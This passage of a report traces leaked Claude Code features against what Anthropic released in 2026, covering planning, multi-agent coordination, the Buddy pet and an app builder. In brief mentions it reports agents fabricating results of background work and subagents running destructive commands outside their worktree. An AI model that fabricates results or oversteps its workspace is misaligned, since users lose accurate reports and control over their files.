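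Because the terminal stays free while the cloud session plans, the developer can change code that the plan covers. If the developer renames a function during that time, the finished plan will use the old name, and Claude has to detect the mismatch when it carries out the plan. Planning in the terminal carries less of this risk, mostly because the developer has to wait for the plan.

AI Productivity's *Claude Code 'Ultraplan' Mode Spotted for Max 20x Subscribers* reports that Ultraplan appeared without an announcement on 4 April, four days after the leak, for people on Anthropic's most expensive individual plan, which costs about $200 a month. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a research preview in its digest for 6–10 April, under the same name as in the leaked code. Anthropic is unlikely to have built it in four days, so it was probably close to finished when the source code leaked.

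Anthropic removed Ultraplan on 4 August, in version 2.1.222. *Claude Code v2.1.222 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists the removal as one of two changes in that version that broke existing workflows. In its notice, Anthropic gives no specific reason and says only that research previews may change or disappear based on feedback. It directs users to local plan mode and ordinary cloud sessions.

Other changes had made Ultraplan less necessary. From May, developers could watch all their sessions in one list, and from July, subagents ran in the background by default, so a long job no longer had to tie up the developer. These changes may explain the removal, but they don't replace everything Ultraplan did. In its notice, Anthropic doesn't say whether either substitute lets developers comment on individual sections of a plan.

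Teleporting remained available after Ultraplan was removed, and two days after the removal Anthropic added a hint in cloud sessions on how to continue them locally with `claude --teleport`. AI Code to Success had described Teleport as packing up a whole session, including its "local variables and execution stack", so that a developer could change machines without syncing the code. The released command does less than that. Since July it has warned developers when the repository on their machine doesn't match the session's, which suggests that they still need their own copy of the code.

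### Coordinator mode

Claude Code had subagents long before the leak, and developers had been able to define their own since July 2025. Coordinator mode would have changed the main agent's job. According to a report by TestingCatalog, a news account on X, reposted by longform.social, Claude would concentrate on planning the work and combining the results, and leave the implementation to parallel subagents.

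For example, suppose an online shop wants to accept discount codes. The change affects three modules: the database that stores orders, the code that calculates prices, and the checkout page. The times in this example are invented, but the order of the work is realistic.

1. Three subagents each read one module and report how it works. They can do this in parallel, in 5 minutes.
2. The coordinator waits for all three reports and then decides how the modules will represent a discount, for example as a percentage. This takes another 5 minutes.
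3. Three subagents write the changes in parallel. Pricing takes 20 minutes, the checkout page 15 and the database 10, so this step takes 20.
4. When all three have finished, a subagent tests a complete purchase with a discount code for 10 minutes, and the coordinator checks the result.

One agent working alone would take 15 minutes to read, 5 to decide, 45 to write and 10 to test, for a total of 75. With the coordinator, the job takes 40 minutes. Adding more subagents would not help unless the coordinator could divide the pricing work, because the other subagents are already waiting for that work to finish.

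Skipping the second step would save 5 minutes but risk losing much more time later. One subagent might store "10" to mean ten per cent while another reads it as ten dollars. Each module could pass its own tests, and the error would appear only when someone tried to buy something. The quality of the coordinator's instructions therefore matters at least as much as the number of subagents.

Anthropic's fixes to related features show what else can go wrong. In agent teams, where a lead agent starts other agents as teammates, a teammate's final answer sometimes failed to reach the lead, which received only a notice that the teammate was available. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.251. In an earlier entry, from 15 July, Anthropic said that Claude now waits for background agents to finish "instead of fabricating results".

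Subagents can also overwrite each other's files. Claude Code can avoid this by giving each one its own worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. But until version 2.1.222, sessions in worktrees and their subagents could run destructive commands against the main copy, according to Ishikawa.

### What Anthropic released instead

No release of coordinator mode under that name was found. Anthropic's changelog has no entry for it between 10 March and 26 August 2026, and *What's new* (2026), the company's series of weekly digests, doesn't mention it up to 11 September. Several released features divide work among agents in other ways.

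| Feature | Date in 2026 | How it divides the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrareview | 16 April | A group of agents in the cloud looks for bugs in the same code |
| Agent teams (experimental) | In use by 18 April | A lead agent starts teammates and receives their answers |
| Agent view (research preview) | 11 May | The developer starts sessions and follows them in one list |
| Dynamic workflows | 28 May | Claude writes a script that directs tens to hundreds of subagents |
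| Messages between sessions | 7 August | Separate sessions pass findings and decisions to each other |

Agent teams are the closest match to coordinator mode, but in June users still had to switch them on with a setting marked experimental. It was also unclear at the time of the leak how much of this was new. The DeepLearning.AI article *Inside Claude Code* describes a controller agent that hands out subtasks to "swarms" with a shared memory, and presents this as an existing part of Claude Code.

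Dynamic workflows run at a larger scale than coordinator mode. A script assigns the tasks, so the main agent doesn't have to decide each step as it goes. ClaudeKit's *updates* lists bug hunts across a whole codebase and migrations of thousands of files as intended uses, and adds that Claude verifies each result before including it in the answer. Three subagents would be enough for the discount codes. In July Anthropic set a default guideline of fewer than 15 agents per workflow, which suggests that most jobs didn't need hundreds.

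Anthropic also changed its limits on delegation several times. On 10 June it let subagents start other subagents, up to five levels deep. On 17 July it capped the total at 200 per session to stop "runaway delegation loops", and on 21 July it limited the number running at once to 20 and turned nesting off by default. It then allowed three levels on 24 July and removed the cap of 200 in August.

Two entries in the table have direct counterparts in the leaked code. AI Code to Success had described Ultrareview as 5 to 20 agents that inspect code from different angles for 10 to 25 minutes. Anthropic released it with the same name and basic design, and was still updating it at the end of October.

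The other is UDS Inbox, which the same article describes as a mailbox through which separate agents exchange messages and files. UDS usually stands for Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one computer. The changelog mentions a "messaging socket" for the feature released in August, so UDS Inbox and that feature are probably the same work, although the released version can also reach a user's sessions on other machines. Under a rule Anthropic introduced in June, a message from another session doesn't count as the user's permission, so one agent can't approve another's risky actions.

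### The voice interface

DeepLearning.AI's article also lists a voice interface among the hidden features, but Anthropic had already mentioned the `/voice` command in its public changelog on 26 March, five days before the leak. According to that entry, Claude Code would now hide the command from users whose account type did not support it, so the command was already in the product. Its exact release date is unclear. Anthropic later called the feature voice mode in the terminal and voice dictation in its VS Code extension. Updates in April and June dealt with dictation language and missing microphones on Linux. The published accounts do not describe a separate, more advanced voice interface in the leaked code.

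### One window for several repositories

On 14 April, Geeky Gadgets reported that Claude's coding tools now had a unified interface for managing multiple repositories. The claim probably came from TestingCatalog, which had posted about a new desktop version of Claude Code the day before. That post described panels for the plan, the subagents' tasks and the code changes, a preview of the running program, and support for working in several repositories at once.

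In *The Desktop Superapp War*, Vaughan (2026) gives the project's internal codename as Epitaxy and says it first surfaced in late March alongside the source leak. VibeCodeHQ distinguishes its evidence more carefully, basing its account of the window on screenshots and attributing only coordinator mode to analysis of the leaked code.

Anthropic released a redesigned Claude Code desktop app on 14 April, the same day as the Geeky Gadgets report. Anthropic's *Blog* (2026) lists the announcement under that date, and VentureBeat's *We tested Anthropic's redesigned Claude Code desktop app and Routines* (2026) gives the same date for the Mac and Windows versions. The claim was therefore largely correct, but it came at most a day before the release.

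The announcement, also published on Anthropic's site as *Riprogettare Claude Code su desktop per gli agenti paralleli*, describes a developer who starts a refactor in one repository, a bug fix in another and test-writing in a third. A sidebar lists the sessions, and the developer can drag the other panels into place. VibeCodeHQ's *Claude Code's Desktop App Just Got a Complete Redesign* (2026) reports that the old app showed a single session. It also mentions the review of changes and the live preview that TestingCatalog had predicted.

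But "several repositories" can mean a separate session for each repository or one session with access to all of them. Suppose a company keeps its website and its payment service in separate repositories and wants to rename a field that both use. In the redesigned app, the developer could run a session for each repository side by side. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session has its own history and project folder, so the developer would have to make sure that both used the same new name. A single session with access to both repositories could make the two changes together.

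The second kind of work did not depend on the new window. Since June 2025, the terminal program's `--add-dir` option had let developers add folders, including ones that held other repositories. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the desktop app also lets a developer add several repositories to one cloud session. Geeky Gadgets' phrase "work across several codebases simultaneously" could describe either kind of work.

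The larger difference from the reports of 13 April is who directs the agents. TestingCatalog had reported that coordinator mode, with Claude as the orchestrator, was in development alongside the new window. In its announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Redesigns Claude App on Desktop for Parallel Agents*, Anthropic gave that role to the developer: "many things in flight, and you in the orchestrator seat".

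## Buddy, the terminal pet

Buddy was a small creature, drawn in text characters, that sat beside Claude Code's input box and wrote no code. Anthropic released it on 1 April 2026, the day after the leak, and removed it about a week later. Buddy's leaked code, unlike Kairos's, contained dates, so readers can compare the apparent plan with what happened.

### What the code defined

*Claude Code Buddy/Companion* (2026), an analysis of the leaked source, found six files that fully define the pet's appearance and traits. Two other files were missing, one that ran the `/buddy` command and one that produced the pet's comments. The bundler probably dropped them, as it did the missing parts of Kairos.

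Eleven of the 18 species are real animals: axolotl, capybara, cat, duck, goose, octopus, owl, penguin, rabbit, snail and turtle. The others are a dragon, a ghost, a robot, a blob, a cactus, a mushroom and a "chonk", internet slang for a fat animal. Each pet has one of six eye styles and scores for debugging, patience, chaos, wisdom and snark. Its rarity tier sets a minimum for these scores and determines whether it can have a hat. A few pets are "shiny", a term from collecting games for a rare variant.

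| Tier | Chance | Floor for the scores | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 5 | Never |
| Uncommon | 25% | 15 | Possible |
| Rare | 10% | 25 | Possible |
| Epic | 4% | 35 | Possible |
| Legendary | 1% | 50 | Possible |

The program gives every pet one strong score, at least 50 points above the floor, and one weak score, close to the floor or below it. The best score can reach about 84 in a common pet, but it is always 100, the maximum, in a legendary pet, because the floor there is 50.

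The scores did not affect how well Claude Code programmed. *Claude Code Buddy* (2026), a companion analysis of the product design, predicts that they would affect the tone of the pet's remarks, so a pet with a high snark score would be sarcastic. This is plausible, but the file that would confirm it is missing.

The pet "hatched" when a user first ran `/buddy`. A model wrote a name and a short personality for it, and the program saved both in the user's configuration file. `/buddy pet` made hearts float above the pet for two and a half seconds, and `/buddy off` hid the pet. If the user addressed the pet by name, the main model had instructions to reply in one line or less and leave the rest to the pet's speech bubble.

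The code also called for the pet to comment each time Claude finished a turn. *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* guesses that a small, cheap model wrote these comments, at about a hundredth of a cent each. Its own assumptions about prices and text length give two to three times that cost, or 2 to 3 cents a day for someone who works through 100 turns.

The programmers wrote all the species names as character codes instead of ordinary text. According to a comment in the source, one name "collides with a model-codename canary", an entry on a list of secret names that Anthropic scans its finished programs for. PicklePixel (2026) identifies the name as capybara in *How I Reverse-Engineered Claude Code's Hidden Pet System*. If that is right, it supports the view that Capybara was a model's codename, but doesn't show which model it referred to.

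### How a user got a pet, and whether they could change it

The program used each user's account ID to choose their pet. It added the fixed text "friend-2026-401" to the ID and ran the result through a hash function, which turns text into a number and always gives the same number for the same text. That number started a pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output looks random but depends entirely on the starting number. The program then used the generator to draw the pet's rarity, species, eyes, hat, shininess and scores, in that order.

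The same account therefore got the same pet every time, and hatching only revealed it. *How Claude Code Generates a Deterministic Terminal Buddy from Your UserID*, from James' Growth Diary, quotes a code comment that describes the generator as "good enough for picking ducks".

A user with both the npm edition of Claude Code and the self-contained one, however, may have had two different pets. The code that James' Growth Diary reproduces uses one hash function when the program runs in Bun and another when it does not, and PicklePixel points out that the two give different numbers for the same ID. The npm edition was still ordinary JavaScript in early April, and Anthropic switched it to a self-contained program only on 17 April. Tensaku's *Someone Hid a Creature Generator Inside Claude Code* told readers to calculate their pets with the non-Bun function, which would have given many of them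 the wrong animal.

Anthropic offered no way to reroll a pet. Users could change its name and personality by editing the configuration file, but not its species or rarity, because the program recalculated those whenever it needed them and ignored any saved values. A comment in the source code gives the reason: "users can't edit their way to a legendary". A new account would bring a new pet, but Anthropic assigns account IDs, so a user who wanted a legendary would need 100 accounts on average.

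Users could get round this by altering the program itself. PicklePixel swapped two variable names in the compiled program, which made the saved values override the calculated ones. The *Claude Code Buddy Guide* describes other tools that tried replacements for "friend-2026-401" until one produced the desired pet, and then wrote that replacement into the program. An early version of PicklePixel's tool could wipe the rest of the configuration file, including login tokens and permissions.

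### The chance of a shiny legendary

In the leaked code, each pet has a 1% chance of being legendary and a separate 1% chance of being shiny, whatever its tier. Some published accounts give the 1% figure for legendary pets and others give it for shiny ones, and both are correct.

Because the draws are independent, the chance of a pet that is both legendary and shiny is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that it also belongs to one particular species is 1 in 180,000. On average, 180,000 accounts would have about 1,800 legendary pets, 1,800 shiny pets and 18 that are both.

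*Claude Code Hidden Features*, a page on the fan site Claude Buddy Checker, gives a higher chance of a shiny pet, about 5%. The page also lists a phoenix and a "voidwalker" among the species, and neither is in the code, so its odds deserve little trust.

### An April Fools' joke or an engagement device

Many readers took Buddy for an April Fools' joke. On Hacker News, the user avaer called it "this year's April Fool's joke". Futurism's *Coder's Pet* reported that the text "friend-2026-401" almost certainly meant a one-off for 1 April.

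Others saw Buddy as a way to keep users attached to the product. Coding Beauty's *Claude Code's new Buddy feature looks like a joke* argues that Anthropic was experimenting with personalisation. *Claude Code Buddy* compares the design to gacha games, in which players draw random prizes, and notes that a permanent pet with a name and a rarity gives people something to grow fond of and show off. But gacha games make money by selling more draws. Because Buddy allowed only one draw and sold nothing, the comparison explains the excitement of hatching a pet better than it explains any business purpose.

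The strongest evidence that Anthropic wanted attention is in the code for the teaser week of 1–7 April, when a rainbow notice appeared for 15 seconds at startup. The program used each computer's local date, so the notice appeared 16 hours earlier in Tokyo than in San Francisco. A programmer explained in a code comment that this would spread out the work of generating names and personalities and create "sustained Twitter buzz instead of a single UTC-midnight spike".

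Buddy could still have been a joke, but the code suggested that Anthropic meant to keep the pet afterwards. Besides the teaser check, it had a function called `isBuddyLive`, which returned "true" from April 2026 onwards and had no end date. According to another comment, the program recalculates a pet's traits partly so that Anthropic can rename species later without breaking existing pets, which would hardly matter for a feature that lasted a week.

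Futurism's argument from "friend-2026-401" is weaker than it looks. The text probably contains the planned start date, but a permanent feature that started on 1 April could have used the same text. Anthropic would have had to keep it unchanged for as long as Buddy existed, because changing it would have given almost everybody a different pet.

### The release and the removal

Anthropic released Buddy on 1 April, the date given in the code. The changelog for version 2.1.89, dated that day, ends with "`/buddy` is here for April 1st" and an invitation to hatch a small creature. Anthropic had switched Buddy off for the public in the previous version, which was the one that leaked, so the flag's setting on 31 March did not show that the feature was a day from release.

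Some of the code did not appear to work at first. *Claude Code Buddy* reports a first-hand test on 1 April in which stroking and muting the pet worked, but it made no spontaneous comments in a whole session. The article offers three possible explanations: Anthropic had not finished this part, another flag was holding it back, or the company was saving it for the full launch that some readers expected in May. One person's session is weak evidence, and a simple fault could also explain the silence.

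Most accounts say Buddy was removed in version 2.1.97, but they disagree on the day. *Claude Code Hidden Features* dates that version to 9 April, while Claude Buddy Checker's *How to Keep Claude Buddy Forever* (2026), on the same fan site, says 10 April. Anthropic's changelog dates it to 8 April and lists version 2.1.98 under 9 April. Users may have noticed the loss only when their copies updated. The version number is better supported, since a bug report in Anthropic's repository, whose title the fan site reproduces, describes Buddy as "completely missing in v2.1.97".

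Anthropic's changelog does not mention the removal, as the fan site says. The 4 April entry listed the removal of two other commands, `/tag` and `/vim`, so Anthropic did not leave out removals as a rule. AI Productivity's *Claude Code v2.1.97 Quietly Drops Buddy Mode Feature* quotes a "changelog entry" that records the removal of a Buddy system prompt, but Anthropic's own entry has no such line. The quoted line may come from an outsider's list of changes to Claude Code's instructions, in which case it is further evidence that version 2.1.97 removed Buddy.

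Buddy is a useful test of how well plans can be read from code, because the source was public before the events and Anthropic dated the releases. Readers who relied on the code got the command and the first day right but did much worse on what came next. *Claude Code /buddy* (RAXXO Studios, 2026) forecast a full rollout from 8 April, the day Anthropic released the version that removed the pet. PicklePixel expected the full launch in May. Anyone who relied on `isBuddyLive` would have expected Buddy to stay indefinitely.

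Anthropic removed Buddy one day after the teaser week ended, which suggests that it may have planned a one-week run from the start. The published files don't show such a plan. In them, only the rainbow notice was set to end on 7 April. Or Anthropic may have changed its mind after the leak spoiled the surprise.

The 1 April forecast was easy to get right because Buddy was nearly finished and tied to a date only a day away. Kairos was much more complicated and had no launch date in its code, so the correct forecast about Buddy lends little support to forecasts about Kairos. The mistakes about Buddy's future are more informative, because readers made them even though they had working code and explicit dates.

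### Requests to bring Buddy back

Users objected by opening three issues in Anthropic's repository within 48 hours, according to Claude Buddy Checker's *Where Did My Claude Buddy Go*. One was the bug report, from people who assumed the disappearance was an accident. The site reports that 511 developers signed another, titled "Bring Back /buddy: 511 Reasons Why". A request titled "you took my friend away" described a chick named Wobbleaux that had kept its owner company through long sessions. Kim, who made *Buddi*, a replacement that puts the pet in a MacBook's notch, recalls Reddit users mourning their animals by name, including "crumblewick my rare axolotl".

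*How to Keep Claude Buddy Forever*, a page on the fan site Claude Buddy Checker, says Anthropic confirmed that Buddy was a limited April Fools' feature and closed issues as "not planned". That fits the wording of the April changelog, but the fan site is the only source for it. Another page on the site, *Claude Buddy Retired*, says there has been no public statement on whether the pet will return. The site also suggests that Anthropic wanted to spare companies the embarrassment of a cartoon dragon appearing in a client demonstration, but this is a guess, and Anthropic's changelog gives no reason.

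By late April Anthropic had published Claude Desktop Buddy, open-source software for a small device that connects to Claude's desktop app over Bluetooth, according to CNX Software's *Anthropic’s open-source Claude Desktop Buddy turns ESP32-S3 devices into interactive AI desk* (2026). The article presents it as an expansion of the terminal pet. According to a project page on DFRobot's community site, it has 18 text-character species, the same number as the original. When Claude needs permission to do something, a light on the device blinks, and the user can approve or refuse with a button.

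## The "Claude Builder" screenshots and what Anthropic released

In April 2026, screenshots of what looked like an app builder inside Claude spread on X. A user would describe an application in ordinary language, and Claude would write it, give it a database and a sign-in page, and put it on the web. Commentators named it "Claude Builder". By December, Anthropic had released several products that overlapped with the tool in the screenshots, but none that matched it.

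### From a post on X to "Claude Builder"

On 12 April an X user, @hysteresis_x, posted a screenshot of what they said was an upcoming Claude feature. *Anthropic May Be About to Drop a Vibe-Coding Feature* (Sherry, 2026) quotes their description of it as a "lovable-like feature where you can build full-stack apps easily". Lovable, a company in Stockholm, sells a tool that builds websites and applications from a description, a practice programmers call vibe coding. A full-stack app includes both the screen people use and the server, database and sign-in behind it.

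PiunikaWeb reports that the images had 1.4 million views almost immediately, and that a second account, @marmaduke091, brought the total to about 5.1 million. Several outlets had covered the images by 14 April. Neither Sherry nor PiunikaWeb explains who @hysteresis_x is or how that person got the images. The person could have been a tester with early access, a user who found a disabled screen in Claude's website, or someone who drew the screens.

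The images came from @hysteresis_x, but on 13 April another X user, Shakthi, wrote that "Anthropic just leaked screenshots" of a feature called "Let's ship something great". Gülen (2026), in *Leaked screenshots reveal Anthropic’s secret full-stack app builder*, reproduces the post. "Let's ship something great" was the greeting on the start screen, so it was probably never the product's name. The label "Claude Builder" appears in Geeky Gadgets' summary of the Universe of AI video. Sherry, PiunikaWeb and Gülen describe the images without using that name, which suggests commentators made it up.

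Enterprise DNA (2026) made the strongest claim, that Anthropic would launch the builder that same week, together with the model Opus 4.7. It attributed the story to The Information, a technology news site, and mentioned odds above 95% on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Enterprise DNA refers only to odds of "an imminent launch", so the bets may have concerned the model alone. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April without the builder. It launched a design tool, Claude Design, later that month. The Information may have meant that tool, and Enterprise DNA may have matched the report to the wrong screenshots.

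### Whether the builder was in the leaked code

Nobody is known to have found the builder in the 31 March source code, so the claim that it exists rests on the screenshots. The closest match among the 89 flags in *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* is the flag for the skill on building Claude apps. Another catalogue, *Major Hidden Features*, lists a flag named TEMPLATES, but describes it as "job templates", not as the starter templates shown in the screenshots.

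This absence is not evidence against the builder, because the leak did not include the code of Claude's chat interface.

Earlier research by the developer AprilNEA is more relevant. AprilNEA had published a GitHub repository about reverse-engineering Claude Code, described as "Anthropic's Hidden Vercel Competitor 'Antspace'". Vercel hosts web applications, so AprilNEA was claiming that Anthropic had its own hosting service. MeshKore's *reverse-engineering-claude-code-antspace* (2026), a directory entry, lists the repository's last activity as 19 March, 12 days before the source leak and more than three weeks before the screenshots, so the screenshots cannot have influenced the finding.

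Antspace is the best independent support for the screenshots, because a builder that publishes apps would need a hosting service. But it is one developer's interpretation, and Anthropic could have wanted a hosting service for other reasons, such as showing programmers the results of their cloud sessions.

### One user's path through the screenshots

Suppose the secretary of a running club, who doesn't program, wants an online album where members can upload race photos. The published descriptions of the screenshots are detailed enough to follow this job from the first prompt to the finished site, and to work out what Anthropic would have needed at each stage.

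The start screen looked like an ordinary chatbot, with the greeting "Let's ship something great" and an animated version of Anthropic's mascot, Claw'd. Noqta's *Leaked Screenshots Reveal Anthropic Building Full-Stack App Builder Inside Claude* (2026) lists templates for chatbots, landing pages (single pages that advertise something) and games. Shakthi's post adds photo albums and gives Space Invaders as an example of a game. The secretary would choose the album template and describe what the club wants. This is the easiest part to build because a template can be a stored prompt or a small finished program for Claude to adapt, and Claude could already write code from a description.

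While Claude worked, the secretary could play a pixel-art dinosaur game, which Sherry compares to the one in Google Chrome. A live preview of the album would then appear.

How hard an app is to preview depends on where its code runs. If everything runs in the visitor's browser, as in Space Invaders, Claude only has to display the page in a protected frame. The album also has to receive and store photos, so to preview it Anthropic would have to run the club's server code on its own machines, keep it apart from other customers' code and restart it after each change. That takes longer, which would explain giving users a game to play while they wait, although a designer could also have added one for fun.

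Next to the preview was a panel called "Recipes", with guided steps for common jobs. PiunikaWeb names four of them:

- Dark mode changes only the colours, so Claude could add it by editing the page.
- Sign-in needs a list of members and a way to check who they are, either with a password or through a service such as Google. The check has to run on a server, because visitors can alter anything that runs in their own browsers.
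- A database would record who uploaded each photo and at which race. The recipe was for "connecting" one, which leaves open whether Anthropic would run the database or link the app to another company's. If Anthropic ran it, Anthropic would also have to look after backups and the members' personal data.
- A security scan needs a program or a second agent that reads the code for common mistakes. In the album, one such mistake would be to let a visitor open private photos by changing a number in the web address.

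The project settings had sections for security, the database, storage, authentication, users, secrets and logs. AIxploria's *Anthropic Is Building an App Builder Inside Claude* also mentions user analytics, and Sherry describes an image of an analytics dashboard. The project settings are the clearest sign that the screenshots showed more than a web page builder.

| Setting | How the club would use it | What it would require |
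|---|---|---|
| Storage | To keep the photos | Space for large files, usually separate from the database |
| Users | To add new members and remove old ones | Accounts that belong to the album |
| Secrets | To hold the key to the club's e-mail service | A protected store that only the server can read |
| Logs | To find out why an upload failed | A running record of what the server does |
| Analytics | To see how many members visit | A count of visits to the published site |

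Finally, the secretary would only have to click "Publish", which Gülen calls one-click deployment. Anthropic, or a company working for it, would then have to keep the album online, handle sudden surges in traffic and take down apps that people use for fraud. Somebody would also have to pay for the server, but the descriptions of the images don't mention a price.

Gülen adds that the builder ran on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading generally available model at the time. A test version would naturally have used that model, so the choice is weak evidence about the design.

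In November Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a product with most of these parts. Its 5 November announcement said users could build and publish web apps by asking a cloud agent (Cursor, 2026). The agent writes the app, creates a database if needed, sets up sign-in and hosting, and asks for any secrets. Before an app goes live, automatic checks look for problems such as exposed passwords, and the app stays offline until it passes or an administrator overrides the result. The combination in the screenshots was therefore technically realistic. But Cursor avoided part of the sign-in problem by putting its customers' team apps behind its own accounts. The running club would need a more open sign-in system, since few of its members are likely to have an account with a programming tool.

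### What Claude could already build

Claude users had been making small apps for some time before the screenshots appeared, using artifacts, which are pages, documents and programs that Claude creates and displays beside a conversation.

In June 2025 Anthropic began letting artifacts call Claude while they run. Anthropic's *Turn ideas into interactive AI-powered apps* (2025) explains the change with flashcards. Before, a user could ask Claude for a set of cards on one topic. Afterward, the user could ask for a flashcard app and share it, and the app would use Claude to write new cards on any topic a visitor chose.

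Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* (2025) says that visitors sign in with their own Claude accounts, and the app's use of Claude counts against their subscriptions. The creator pays nothing, even if thousands of people use the app, and doesn't have to manage an API key, the password a program uses to identify itself to a model provider. The page is now dated 25 July 2025 but contains an update from 17 July, so the feature must be older than that date.

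At launch, these apps could not store anything between visits or connect to outside services. Anthropic added file uploads and mobile access in July. On 21 October 2025, it added persistent storage, which lets an app save data between visits, and support for MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other programs and data.

At least one site was already calling this an app builder. AlternativeTo's *Claude adds app builder within the chatbot* describes a live preview and compares the feature with Lovable, Vercel's v0 and Google's Firebase Studio. The April 2026 headline that Anthropic was putting an app builder inside Claude would have been just as accurate ten months earlier.

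An artifact could have done perhaps half of what the running club needed. Claude could write the gallery, show it as it took shape, save some data between visits and produce a link to share. But members would have to sign in with Claude accounts to use all of the app's features. Anthropic's two announcements don't mention separate accounts for the app, a store for secrets, server logs or a database the owner can open and manage. The new features in the screenshots were therefore the tools for running an app after Claude had written it.

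### The argument about Lovable, Bolt and Replit

The press was mostly interested in the commercial implications. The vibe-coding companies Lovable, Bolt and Replit had grown quickly with products that rely largely on Anthropic's models. If Anthropic released its own builder, it would compete with these customers.

Lovable seemed to have the most to lose. It had raised $330 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $6.6 billion, and reported $200 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Gülen. He also reports that Elena Verna, its head of growth, considered the large AI companies a greater threat than smaller rivals. A forum article, *Lovable scrambles under pressure from Anthropic*, says the launch of Claude Design prompted her to acknowledge this. That is probably wrong, because Gülen had reported her view by 14 April, and Claude Design ran on Opus 4.7, which came out two days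 later.

PiunikaWeb describes a post on X in which Ben Vinegar compared Anthropic to Amazon, which sells other companies' goods alongside its own Amazon Basics versions. In his view, Anthropic can use its platform's usage data to decide which products to copy. A supplier does have that advantage, but Anthropic hardly needed private data to notice that app builders were popular, since Lovable published its own growth figures.

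Other users asked whether Anthropic would cut off its new competitors' access to Claude. The screenshots showed a product and gave no evidence either way, since a company can compete with its customers for years while continuing to sell to them.

Eric Simons, the chief executive of Bolt, responded on X that he had been preparing for this moment "ever since we launched Bolt in Oct ‘24", according to Sherry. He called the market a "growing pie" but thought the easy gains were over, especially for companies that sold to consumers. He expected the winners to concentrate on particular kinds of work in which customers stay for a long time, and to avoid raising so much money that their valuation became a burden. He added that Bolt used models from several suppliers, as well as open models and some of its own.

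Simons was also describing the strategy Bolt had already chosen. Asplund reports in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*, an interview for the research firm Sacra, that people who built personal projects on Bolt soon left because they could easily switch to another tool. Bolt had therefore turned towards product and engineering teams in companies. A free or cheap builder inside Claude would hurt most in the consumer market that Bolt was leaving, so Simons had less reason to sound worried. His remark about valuations would also apply much more to Lovable than to Bolt, although Sherry does not report that he named a rival.

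Anton Osika of Lovable and Amjad Masad of Replit had not mentioned the screenshots online when Sherry wrote on 14 April. Anthropic had not replied to his magazine's request for comment.

Osika addressed the wider question in July, on stage in Paris with the investor Mark Cuban. According to *Mark Cuban* (Constantin, 2026), Cuban argued that Lovable and Replit could survive because they offer services that a language model alone does not. Osika said that founders could now use Lovable to register a company and set up payments as well as write an app. Cuban has invested in Lovable, and his argument works best against a competitor that sells only a model. The builder in the screenshots would have had a database, sign-in and hosting, the most basic of those extra services. It would not have registered a company, so Lovable would still have stood apart because of its newer services.

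Lovable remained an Anthropic customer. In late November 2026, Anthropic's website still carried the customer story *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*, in which Osika praises Claude's coding and conversation. It gives Lovable's recurring revenue as $400 million a year and its output as more than 200,000 projects a day, twice the daily figure Gülen had given. The story is undated, so it is unclear how much of this growth came after April.

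Lovable was also a partner. The forum article names it as one of six companies in the Claude Marketplace at its launch in March 2026, a month before the screenshots. A business that has already committed to spend money with Anthropic can use some of it on partners' products through the marketplace. *Lovable*, Anthropic's marketplace listing, advertises databases, secure login and file uploads, and adds that Lovable now connects directly to Claude.ai. A Claude user could therefore get most of the features shown in the screenshots by using Lovable.

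### Claude Design

Claude Design was the first release that people compared with the screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Claude Design*, a user describes a visual, Claude makes a first version in the style of the user's company, and the user refines it. The tool can produce working prototypes as well as pictures. Appwrite, which sells a competing app builder, reports that the prototypes can include video, 3D graphics and built-in AI, and that Claude Design can learn a company's style from its code and design files.

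With Claude Design, the secretary would also start by describing the album and get a preview to adjust. The process differs once the album has to store photos. Claude Design exports the result as a web page, a PDF or a presentation, or packages it for Claude Code to turn into a finished program. The secretary, who doesn't program, would probably stop there.

*Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* helps explain why Anthropic could release this tool so soon. This technical analysis examines the data that passed between a browser and Anthropic's servers in one session. It finds a 30,240-character system prompt, 55 tools, a subagent that checks the work, and the ordinary Opus 4.7 model. One session can't reveal everything on Anthropic's side, but if the analysis is roughly right, Claude Design consists mostly of instructions and tools around an existing model. The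 builder in the screenshots would have needed those too, plus servers, databases and staff to maintain other people's live websites.

Anthropic relied on a partner, the web hosting company Netlify, for publishing. Netlify announced that users could connect an account and publish a design as a live site from Claude Design's "Share" menu or by typing "Deploy to Netlify", and could later change the design and publish it again. A user who wants a database or sign-in has to add them on Netlify, by running Claude Code in Netlify's Agent Runners service. This is close to the Publish button in the screenshots, but Netlify runs the site. Anthropic still recommended Netlify for deployment in November, in a marketplace listing titled *Netlify Enterprise*.

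Claude Design began as a research preview for paying customers. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) reports that the company took it out of beta on 8 October and made it available to everyone, including people on the free plan.

### Artifacts after the screenshots

Anthropic extended artifacts to Claude Code on 18 June. A programmer can ask for a page that explains the current work, such as a timeline of a server failure with the suspect changes and a chart of errors. The page updates as Claude Code works, and colleagues who have it open see the new version at once.

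These pages resemble the screenshots mainly in having a live view and a share link. At launch, only signed-in members of the author's organisation could open them, and nobody could make them public, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts*. Digital Applied's *Claude Code Artifacts* (2026) adds that they have no server part, cannot contact other websites and may not exceed 16 MiB, which would hold only a handful of race photos. Noqta (2026) reports that Anthropic later opened the feature to its individual paid plans, Pro and Max.

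In July, Anthropic also promoted a browser inside Claude Code's desktop app (Hall, 2026, *Anthropic highlights Claude Code's in-app browser on the desktop*). It offers something like the builder's live preview in a product for people who already write software.

During the autumn, Anthropic expanded what Claude could make. In September it merged its chat product with Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and included tools for documents and presentations, according to *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026). On 8 October it added dashboards, which read from a company's existing database and stay current as the data changes. They could chart the album's visitors if the club already collected that information, but they don't supply a database for a new app. Anthropic announced spreadsheets and whiteboards on 10 November in *Working with Claude Sheets,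 Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026).

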